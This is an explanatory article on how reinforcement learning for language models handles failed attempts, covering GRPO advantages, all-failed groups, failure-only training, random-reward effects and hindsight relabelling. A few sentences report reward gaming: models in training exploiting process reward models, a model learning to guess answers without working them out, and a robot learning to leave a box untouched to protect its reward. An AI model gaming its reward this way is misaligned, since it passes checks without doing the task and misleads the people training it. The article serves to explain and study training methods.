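# Learning from failures in AI training: what failed attempts, near misses and constraint violations can teach a model

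## What a pass-or-fail reward keeps of a failed attempt, and what it drops

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making the behaviour that led to better scores more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, code that must pass tests, and tasks that a software agent carries out on websites.

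On hard tasks most attempts fail, and in the most common set-up each failure receives only a score of zero. Researchers disagree about how much this wastes. Some have built methods to learn more from failed attempts, others think the zero is enough, and others drop failures from the training data altogether. The answer depends on how training uses the score to change the model.

### From an attempt to an update

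Suppose a workshop asks an agent to buy a replacement part for under $50. The agent searches, opens the pages of seven suppliers, checks that the part fits, compares prices, and orders one that costs $52.

The full record of this errand, called a trajectory or rollout, includes the instruction, everything the model wrote and did, and every page the websites returned. It can easily run to tens of thousands of tokens. An outcome-only reward gives the whole trajectory one score at the end, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The part cost more than $50, so this trajectory scores 0.

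Most current methods turn scores into training through a policy gradient. The "policy" is just the model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the basic form as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot R(y)\right]$$

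where x is the task, y is the model's output, y_t is its t-th token, θ stands for the model's weights and R(y) is the reward. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that token y_t becomes more likely. The reward multiplies it. In practice, trainers first subtract a baseline, so that an attempt counts by how much better or worse it did than expected. That difference is the advantage. A positive advantage makes every token of the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

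The update treats every token in an attempt alike, even if the agent compared the suppliers flawlessly and went wrong only at the last click. Working out which steps caused a result is called credit assignment, and the basic policy gradient does it only by averaging over many attempts. Steps that appear mostly in successes become more likely on balance, while the updates to steps that appear equally in successes and failures roughly cancel. The averaging needs a lot of attempts, and some of them have to succeed.

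### A group of eight

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), instead samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each against the group's average. GRPO avoids the second network, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so trainers usually run it with many more attempts per problem.

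If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses this unnormalised version for its comparisons. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, giving +1.73 and −0.58. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that, with this division, a correct attempt's weight is the square root of the ratio of wrong attempts to correct ones, so a lone success among eight attempts gets 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38.

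If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is also 0. The group produces no update, and rescaling the advantages doesn't change that. In *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) stress that the advantages are exactly zero and that finer comparisons don't help. Some GRPO variants compare individual steps across attempts, but if every attempt failed, every step inherits the same return of zero.

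All-failed groups are common when tasks are hard. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts fails entirely with probability (1−p)^G. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight fails entirely about 92% of the time, so it takes on average about 13 groups, or just over a hundred attempts, to get one that contains a success. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, but even a group that large fails entirely about 53% of the time at the same success rate. A group in which every attempt succeeds also provides no gradient, so *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the full probability of a wasted group as p^G + (1−p)^G. It adds that when p is exactly zero, no way of choosing which problems to sample can create a gradient.

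Groups are much more likely to produce an update when the success rate is moderate. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups contain both outcomes and so produce an update. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that in groups of 16, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 18.5% at a success rate of 10% to 0.33% at 30%.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Yang and colleagues describe a chain of steps in which the model has a fixed probability of getting each step right and is rewarded only at the end. If that probability is one half and the chain has ten steps, about one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and it takes around 128 groups of eight attempts to produce the first success.

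Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Train Less, Learn More* that more than 35% of problems got no correct attempt in their GRPO training runs on models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They found that checkpoints with more such problems scored worse on tests, with a correlation of −0.86. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a worse model fails more problems whatever the cause.

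Pass@k, a measure used throughout this literature, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the problem counts as a miss at pass@8.

### How much a verdict can carry

There is also a more general argument that outcome-only rewards are thin. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If success has probability p, a verdict carries on average

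$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at 1 when p is one half. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.08, because the verdict is nearly always the "no" that one would have guessed. The length of the attempt appears nowhere in the formula.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of 8 fails entirely | Average bits per verdict | Bits when the verdict is "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
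| 1% | 92% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 66% | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 20% | 17% | 0.72 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

*LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, set off a public debate with its version of the argument. The article concerned LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. It argued that supervised learning, in which the model imitates a given text, provides information at every token, while policy gradients provide a fixed amount per attempt. For attempts thousands of tokens long, it estimated that supervised learning provides roughly 1,000 times as much information per token. The company's mathematics run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which at one bit per attempt gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA for that model had 3 million parameters. A small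 LoRA therefore ought to have enough capacity, and in the experiments it matched training of the full model.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) extends the count to agents. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the ceiling is one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, it may be one bit per million tokens, compared with perhaps 3 bits per token late in pretraining. According to the article, these figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, and graded rewards could raise them. A bit about whether the task succeeded may also be far more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

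The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects the replies to Thinking Machines and tests them on a toy problem with a single correct answer. The machine-learning researcher Rishabh Agarwal objected that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the model's weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. He is right, and the last column of the table shows the size of the difference. But his objection is compatible with the bound, because successes that carry more information are also rarer. At a success rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits and a failure 0.014, so the average is 0.08 bits. Normalised GRPO already does some of what Agarwal wants by giving a lone success a weight of 2.65, but it gives the same weight when that success is a lucky guess.

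Susan Zhang's more fundamental objection, in the same collection, is that the limit of one bit per attempt comes from giving a single binary score at the end. If the intermediate steps are scored too, the limit rises with the number of steps. The limit is therefore a choice of reward design, and much of the work on learning from failures amounts to choosing a different design.

*sft v rl* argues that an update carries no more information about the right answer than the reward does, though some of the replies suggested it might because it has millions or billions of entries. In the paper's toy problem, the attempt comes from the model alone, so the reward is the only thing in the update that depends on the right answer. The verdicts on a group of eight attempts carry at most log₂(9), about 3.2 bits, rather than 8, because attempts that end in the same answer get the same verdict and only one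 answer is right.

### Why so few bits go so far

Reinforcement learning often produces large gains in language models within a few hundred updates, which is faster than the bit count alone would suggest. The most likely explanation is that the reward depends only on whether an attempt meets the requirement, such as a part costing less than $50. Next-token prediction rewards a model for getting every detail of a text right, and most of those details have no bearing on that requirement.

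Morris and colleagues accept the low count and describe the mechanism. Features of an attempt that matter for success correlate with the reward and the rest do not, so over repeated sampling the signal from the relevant features accumulates while the rest cancels out. A worked solution without a reward offers no such way to tell them apart. To test this, they limited training to 13 parameters (26 bytes) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%.

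The fifteen-point gain is striking, but some of it may come from learning how to present an answer. The same untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K under the paper's other set-up, which used a different prompt format. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

The caveat fits the explanation well. A few well-aimed bits can select among things a model already does some of the time, but they could not teach it English. *DeepSeekMath* reported an early sign of this. Its training made the correct answer win more often in a majority vote over many attempts, but it did not raise pass@k. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. When a model never solves a problem, there is no correct attempt for the reward to select.

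### What the zero leaves out

The proof that a verdict carries at most one bit assumes that the attempt itself gives no information about the right answer. That assumption is reasonable for a mathematics problem worked out in text alone, but it is false for the purchasing agent, whose trajectory contains seven suppliers' prices and a checkout total of $52, all from outside the model. The bound limits what the verdict adds, not the information in the pages the agent read. The policy gradient uses those pages only as context for the model's own tokens.

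With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO gives every attempt in an all-failed group an advantage of 0, even when the attempts made different mistakes that need different remedies. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a real group of eight failures on a programming problem. Four attempts ran out of space without calling the available code interpreter, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three used the interpreter up to the turn limit and settled on an algorithm with a faulty design.

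Yang and colleagues tried to use such differences. When every attempt in a group fails, their method gives higher scores to attempts that reached more new observations than to attempts that went in circles. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 86.7% to 92.2%. Random scores gave 83.6%, worse than using no scores, so the content of the failures seems to have mattered. However, the score did not measure closeness to success. When the researchers resumed 246 pairs of failed attempts from where they had stopped, the attempt that had reached more new observations succeeded 4.47% of the time and the other 3.25%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

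For the $52 order, the zero drops at least five things, and each has its advocates.

- What the attempt achieved. The agent found a part that fits and bought it. Proponents of hindsight relabelling would swap the instruction for one that the agent did fulfil, say "buy this part for under $55", and train on the attempt as a success.
- Which step failed. The seven comparisons may have been sound and the choice wrong. Proponents of process supervision want a score for each step, often from a process reward model, a second model trained for that job.
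- Why it failed. The agent may have forgotten the limit, or read it as a rough target, or missed a delivery charge. A critique in words can name the cause, and self-distillation is one way to train on it. Hübotter and colleagues give a programming case in which the environment returned "division by zero", the line number and the input that triggered it, all of which a pass-or-fail reward would reduce to 0.
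- How close it came. The order was $2 over, which makes it a near miss in the sense of an attempt that almost succeeded. An order at $49.90 would be a near miss in the other sense, a success that almost broke a limit, and it would score a full 1.
- Which limit it broke. Overspending is a constraint violation, and the zero is the same one that the agent would have received for buying nothing. Researchers who work on constraints and near misses want separate signals for them.

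A graded reward keeps more of a failed attempt than a pass-or-fail reward does, but it can still drop how far the attempt missed a requirement. *WebShop* (2022) is a simulated shopping site where agents buy products to match written instructions. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) describes its reward as the share of requirements the purchase meets, including the price limit, multiplied by a factor for the type of product. If the workshop had asked for two attributes and one option, the $52 part would meet three of the four requirements, missing only the price limit, and score 0.75. The same part at $520 would also score 0.75. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes WebShop's stricter measure, the success rate, which counts only a perfect score of 1, so both purchases would fail.

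Under GRPO, partial credit can also reinforce a failed attempt. *CoRPO* (2025) shows that a failed attempt gets a positive advantage whenever the rest of its group did worse. For example, if the $52 purchase is grouped with seven attempts that bought the wrong thing within budget and scored 0.25 each, the average score is about 0.31. The overspending attempt then gets an advantage of about +0.44, and training makes it more likely.

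Two groups would leave the reward for a failed attempt at zero. One holds that pass-or-fail rewards, given enough attempts, teach the model everything it needs. The other would rather not train on failures at all.

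## The view that the verdict alone is enough

A model can learn from a score of zero even though the score comes with no correction. The probabilities of everything the model might write add up to one, so when training makes a failed attempt less likely, other attempts become more likely. If those are better on average than the one that failed, the model improves even though nobody has worked out what went wrong.

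Supporters of this view also have practical reasons. A program that checks a final answer takes little compute to run and is fairly hard to fool. DeepSeek gave up on process reward models, which score each step, partly because models in training learn to exploit them. A theorem also shows that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes takes at most polynomially more data than learning from scored steps. The most direct evidence, though, comes from an experiment that removed the successes from training.

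### Two halves of the same objective

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and split the training loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{PSR}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y:\,r=1}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{NSR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y:\,r=-1}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

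Minimising the first loss raises the probability of correct attempts, and the paper calls this positive sample reinforcement. Minimising the second, called negative sample reinforcement, lowers the probability of wrong attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning does both at once. A trainer can also do only one, by discarding the failures or the successes before each update.

In theory, training only on successes is equivalent to training only on failures. Every attempt is either right or wrong, so the total probability of right attempts and the total probability of wrong attempts add up to 1, and lowering one total raises the other by the same amount. The two methods differ in practice because a trainer sees only a handful of attempts. Success-only training raises the probability of the successes the model happened to produce, while failure-only training lowers the probability of the failures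 it produced and leaves the model's existing probabilities to determine which other attempts become more likely.

Zhu and colleagues show this at the level of single tokens. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model wrote token y in a wrong attempt, the update changes the logit of each token v in proportion to

$$\Delta z_v \propto \begin{cases} -\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v = y \\ +\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{if } v \neq y \end{cases}$$

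where π is a token's current probability. For a correct attempt the signs are reversed. Suppose there were three possible tokens, A, B and C, and the model wrote A. The table also shows the probabilities after a single step of size 1.

| Token | Probability | Logit change if the attempt was wrong | New probability | Logit change if the attempt was right | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
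| A (written) | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.504 | +0.24 | 0.689 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.383 | −0.18 | 0.226 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.06 | 0.113 | −0.06 | 0.085 |

(The policy gradient based on log-probabilities drops the common factor of 0.6, which gives −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The direction is the same.)

After a failure, B's probability rises three times as much as C's because it was already three times as high. After a success, B and C both become less likely, even if B would also have led to a correct answer. Repeated updates on successes concentrate the model on the solutions it found first, which is why success-only training loses diversity.

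The formula also explains why penalizing whole attempts doesn't damage the model's grammar. A wrong solution consists mostly of ordinary words that the model was nearly certain about, and a token with probability 0.99 has its logit changed by only −0.0099. The updates against a mistake also end once the model no longer makes it.

But the formula doesn't depend on whether B is good. Even if C is the right choice, B still gets three times the push, and the model has to try B and fail before B's probability falls again. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and describe the method as refining what the model already knows rather than introducing new behaviour.

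### What failure-only training achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with eight attempts per problem. They tested the models on the MATH test set and two American school competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they sampled 256 answers to each test problem so they could measure pass@k for every k up to 256.

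| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 | AMC pass@1 | AMC pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Success-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failure-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
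| Weighted mix | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

A model trained only on failures came within a point of PPO on MATH at pass@1. It also kept all of its coverage at pass@256. Success-only training lost almost six points at pass@256 and was already worse than no training by pass@4. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the gap between failure-only training and GRPO at pass@256 is one problem.

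Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy stayed close to the original model's level under failure-only training and dropped quickly under success-only training.

The Qwen3-4B result shows most clearly that making wrong attempts less likely can be enough to bring out a skill the model already has. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, the model already scored 94.5% on MATH. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking switched off. Failure-only training brought its score to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%, while success-only training didn't improve it at all.

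However, performance declined after several hundred updates of failure-only training. It did not decline with the weighted mix in the last row of the table, which gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures. So even in the paper that argues for training on failures, the most reliable method includes some successes.

### When the model lacks the skill

Success-only and failure-only training stop being interchangeable when success is rare. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. Both kinds of training have the same expected update, but failure-only training has to estimate it from the 99% of attempts that fail, each of which carries almost no information. If the gradients of right and wrong attempts are similar in size, the failure-only estimate has about 99 times the variance of the success-only one. At a success rate of 50%, the two are equally noisy. At 63%, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B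 started on the MATH test, failure-only training is less noisy, so Zhu and colleagues were testing it where it ought to do well.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared failure-only and success-only training against DAPO, an extension of GRPO that learns from both. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests included mathematics, a set of synthetic logic puzzles called SynLogic, and "Operation" problems, which define new mathematical operations for the model to apply. The researchers also ran DAPO with random rewards.

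| Model and test | Before training | DAPO | Failure-only | Success-only | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 57.5 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 |

On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, failure-only training brought no improvement. Success-only training helped, though not as much as DAPO. Both methods had little to train on because few groups of attempts at these puzzles contained both successes and failures, so that shortage alone does not explain why only one of them worked.

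Wu and colleagues conclude that failure-only training works when the model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. Llama's mathematics result doesn't quite fit. They class it as a weak match between model and task, yet failure-only training kept 4.4 of DAPO's 6.1 points and did slightly better than success-only training. A simpler reading is that the model has to succeed reasonably often on its training problems, which Llama could do in mathematics but neither model could do on the puzzles.

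Even a capable model is no guarantee. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models built on Qwen, with 300 updates each:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either half alone, but less than with both. Failure-only training roughly matched DAPO at pass@32 and did not beat it.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, got worse with either half alone.
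- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress on failures alone and sometimes produced garbled text. On successes alone it learned to guess answers without working them out.

The token formula predicts the garbled text if training goes on long enough, because each update takes probability away from whatever the model just wrote and gives some of it to tokens that make no sense. Tang and colleagues report that failure-only training produced the most new word sequences. They interpret this as discovery, but gibberish would also raise that count.

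The weighted mix did better in their experiments, with an average score about one point above DAPO's on each of the three models. Giving failures more weight than usual may well be a good idea, even where training on failures alone is not.

Training on successes also protects the good steps in failed attempts. When a step appears in both, the updates that make it more likely roughly cancel those that make it less likely. Failure-only training has no updates of the first kind, so only the model's own confidence protects sound steps such as the purchasing agent's price comparisons. *ResRL* (2026) raises this objection even to training that keeps the successes but gives failures extra weight. Its method compares the model's internal representations of right and wrong attempts, and penalises only the part of a wrong attempt that the right ones do not share.

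Training on failures alone makes sense even when successes are plentiful if the successes can't be trusted. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few public tests may still have bugs. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 67% of the programs that passed such tests were wrong, depending on the benchmark. Their method therefore never reinforces a pass. It only makes failures less likely, and does so more strongly when more of the group passed.

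The failure-only method raised Qwen3-4B's pass@512 on the programming benchmark CodeContests from 51.1% to 67.0%, while GRPO lowered it to 48.5%. But GRPO raised pass@1 from 25.0% to 37.2%, while the failure-only method raised it to only 26.9%, so someone who wants a single answer would choose GRPO here.

Xu and colleagues interpret the pass@512 result as a real expansion of what the model can solve, beyond the refinement that Zhu and colleagues describe. They may be right, but a large pass@512 gain could also come from problems the model could already solve very occasionally. If training raises the success rate on such a problem from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, the chance of solving it within 512 attempts rises from 23% to 92%, which makes the problem look newly solvable.

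### The trouble with random rewards

Most of the good results for failure-only training come from Qwen models doing mathematics, and these models improve at mathematics under almost any training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

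A random reward contains no information about the answer, so the improvement must have another source. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in PPO and GRPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability beyond a set fraction, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one at 0.9 never reaches it because a 20% increase would take it above 1. Random updates therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does most. For this model, that included writing out its reasoning as code, which is associated with higher accuracy. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of answers that used code this way rose from about 65% to over 90%.

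Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations instead. Correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones did not.

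Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues found no sign that either model had memorised the Operation problems, yet random rewards raised Qwen's score on them from 27.2% to 53.6%. The effect also occurs outside Qwen. Llama gained almost nine points on the same problems, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training on OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models to find out what a model can already do. *Checking the Checkers* calls the cause an open question.

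Some of the gain may not require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers in this area, including *Spurious Rewards*, understate how well the models did before training.

None of this refutes Zhu and colleagues, but their experiment should be compared with training on random rewards rather than with the untrained model. Wu and colleagues' results allow that comparison. On MATH-500, failure-only training beat random rewards by 11 points with Qwen and 10 points with Llama, so in mathematics the models did learn something from the verdicts on failed attempts. But random rewards did better by two points with Llama on Operation problems and by almost nine points with Qwen on logic puzzles, so those results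 give no evidence that the models learned anything from the failures.

### When every attempt fails

Groups in which every attempt fails are also a problem for the outcome-only view, because GRPO produces no update from them. Zhu and colleagues' version of failure-only training does produce one, because it uses the raw reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. That update pushes the model away from all eight attempts but doesn't indicate a better direction.

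DAPO drops these groups, in which all attempts at a problem got the same score, and samples more problems to fill the batch. This keeps the updates informative, but the dropped attempts take as much compute to generate as any others, and the hardest problems stay out of training until the model happens to solve one. On very hard tasks, sampling may find no usable groups. Wu and colleagues allowed two rounds of sampling per batch on the logic puzzles. Early in training, both rounds sometimes produced no usable groups, and at other times they had to duplicate the few usable attempts to fill the batch.

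The cost can be large. In a GRPO run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 attempts per problem, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, found that nearly 45% of groups failed entirely at the start and about 35% still did at the end. Their method grades the wrong answers by how confident the model was in them. The idea comes from treating the model as a predictor of which answers are correct and fitting it by maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method. The resulting gradient contains a term for wrong answers that GRPO lacks, and it amounts to giving each wrong answer the reward

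$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi}{D-\bar\pi}$$

where G is the number of attempts, π̄ is the average probability of the answer's tokens (a geometric mean, so that long answers don't automatically look unconfident), and D reflects the difficulty of the problem. In an all-failed group nobody can estimate D from the successes, so Feng and colleagues set it to twice the largest π̄ in the group.

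If four wrong answers have average token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, D is 1.8 and the fractions are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5. After dividing by four and subtracting the average, the advantages are about −0.07, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The method therefore makes the two most confident answers less likely and the other two more likely, although all four are wrong. It assumes that confident mistakes do more than hesitant ones to keep the model from finding better answers. In case that is wrong, the method limits the damage by giving all-failed groups only a quarter of the weight of other groups.

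With this change, pass@1 on MATH rose from 54.1% to 56.6% for Llama and from 67.1% to 68.6% for Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged over two runs, and pass@16 rose by about two to three points. The method also changes the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups, so Feng and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Llama with another training set. GRPO scored 56.9%. Changing rewards only in mixed groups gave 57.4%, only in all-failed groups 58.1%, and in both 58.6%.

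Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from groups that GRPO would have ignored. But that test was a single run, and the differences are small. Feng and colleagues also didn't try replacing confidence with random scores, the control that Yang and colleagues used for their own all-failed groups.

Xu and colleagues gave zero weight to groups in which every attempt failed. They reasoned that a model can learn from failures what to avoid, but not which other answers to make more likely. Their method did better than versions that penalise every failure equally, but it also gives less weight to groups with only a few passes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring the groups that failed entirely.

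Feng and colleagues list several other remedies. Some compare attempts with a different baseline, so that a group of failures still gets negative advantages. Another uses entropy to tell the failures apart. Another gives hard problems more attempts, and is the only one of these that can add a correct attempt to the group.

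## The view that a failed attempt is a success at another task

Sampling more attempts can add a success to a group of failures. Hindsight relabelling adds one by changing the task to one that a failed attempt did achieve. Researchers developed it for robots, whose goals are positions in space, and later adapted it to language agents, where a person or a model has to write the new goal in words.

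### How Hindsight Experience Replay works

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced its method with the example of a hockey player who shoots wide of the net. The missed shot still shows how to score if the net were further to the right.

The agent receives its goal as an input, alongside the current state of the world. Training then works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a goal, and the trainer stores every step: the state, the action, the next state, the goal and the reward.
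2. The trainer copies the attempt and replaces the goal with one that the attempt did reach. In the simplest version, this is the state in which it ended.
3. The trainer recomputes the reward at every step for the new goal.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of original and relabelled copies.

The swap is legitimate because the goal affects what the agent does but not how the world responds. If pressing a switch turned on a light, it would have done so whatever the agent was trying to achieve. The learning algorithm does have to be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current model would not have chosen.

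Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the method with a string of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent gets a reward of −1 for every step that doesn't reach the target string. Suppose the agent starts at 000 and the target is 111.

| Step | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward if the goal is 111 | Reward if the goal is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
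| 2 | 100 | third | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 101 | first | 001 | −1 | 0 |

With the original goal, every step looks equally bad. With the goal 001, the last step shows that flipping the first bit is right when only that bit is wrong. The attempt also wasted two moves, since flipping the third bit alone would have been enough. The algorithm can learn this once other attempts have taken the shorter route, because it estimates the value of each action instead of imitating the whole attempt. Since the goal is an input to the network, what the network learns about 001 can carry over to 111, which it has never reached.

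An agent would soon reach any three-bit target by chance, but a 40-bit string has about a trillion possible states. In the original experiments, a standard algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. On three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck, and picking up and placing a box), the algorithm failed without relabelling and succeeded almost every time with it. Relabelling helped even when the robot always had the same goal. Rewarding the robot for getting the object closer to the target didn't work on any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. Sometimes the robot learned not to touch the box, because moving it the wrong way reduced its reward.

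In these 2017 experiments, which used very small networks, the robots did best with four or eight substitute goals per step. More than eight made them worse because too little of the original data remained in the mixture. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) reports a similar trade-off with AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with search.

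The method needs goals that the trainer can name and check. Formally, each goal g comes with a test f_g(s), which returns 1 if state s meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't. There also has to be a rule m that turns any state into a goal which that state meets:

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

For the robot arm, the test is whether the object lies close enough to a given position, and m returns the object's position. The trainer can then recompute the reward for any goal without running the attempt again. This is harder to do with mathematics problems, because a wrong solution usually contains a false step, and changing the question doesn't make that step true.

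### When luck looks like skill

The main objection concerns environments where outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an agent can take $1 for certain, or gamble with an even chance of winning $1 or losing $5. The gamble loses $2 on average. The agent tries each option 100 times, and the trainer relabels every attempt with the amount it produced.

The goal "win $1" now has 150 successful examples: 100 in which the agent took the money and 50 in which it gambled and won. The 50 losing gambles are labeled "lose $5" and also count as successes. A model that imitates these examples will gamble a third of the time when asked to win $1, and it will break even on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

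Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove a general version of this for outcome-conditioned policies. These are models trained to predict which action the agent took, given the state and the result that followed. Such a model can reliably reach a goal z only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{t-1},\, I(\tau)=z)$$

where s and a are states and actions and I(τ) is the goal that attempt τ reached. In other words, learning that the attempt reached the goal must not reveal anything more about how the world responded to the agent's actions. The gamble fails this test. Before the result is known the chance of winning is one half, but among attempts that ended with $1 it is 1.

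The proposed correction, ESPER, groups attempts by what the agent did. One network assigns the groups, and training penalises it when those groups help another network predict the world's next state. ESPER then labels each attempt with its group's average result instead of its own. In the example, the safe attempts would be labelled $1 and all the gambles −$2, so a request for $1 would lead to the safe choice. On a scale where 1 is the best possible expected result, ESPER raised performance from 0.57 to 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048, and from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random.

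Hindsight Experience Replay is less prone than pure imitation to overrating a gamble, because it also keeps each attempt with its original goal, where a lost gamble counts as a failure. But the relabelled copies add wins and no losses to the data for the goal "win $1", so the gamble still looks better than it is. *ARCHER* (2018) proposes "aggressive rewards" to counter bias in the method.

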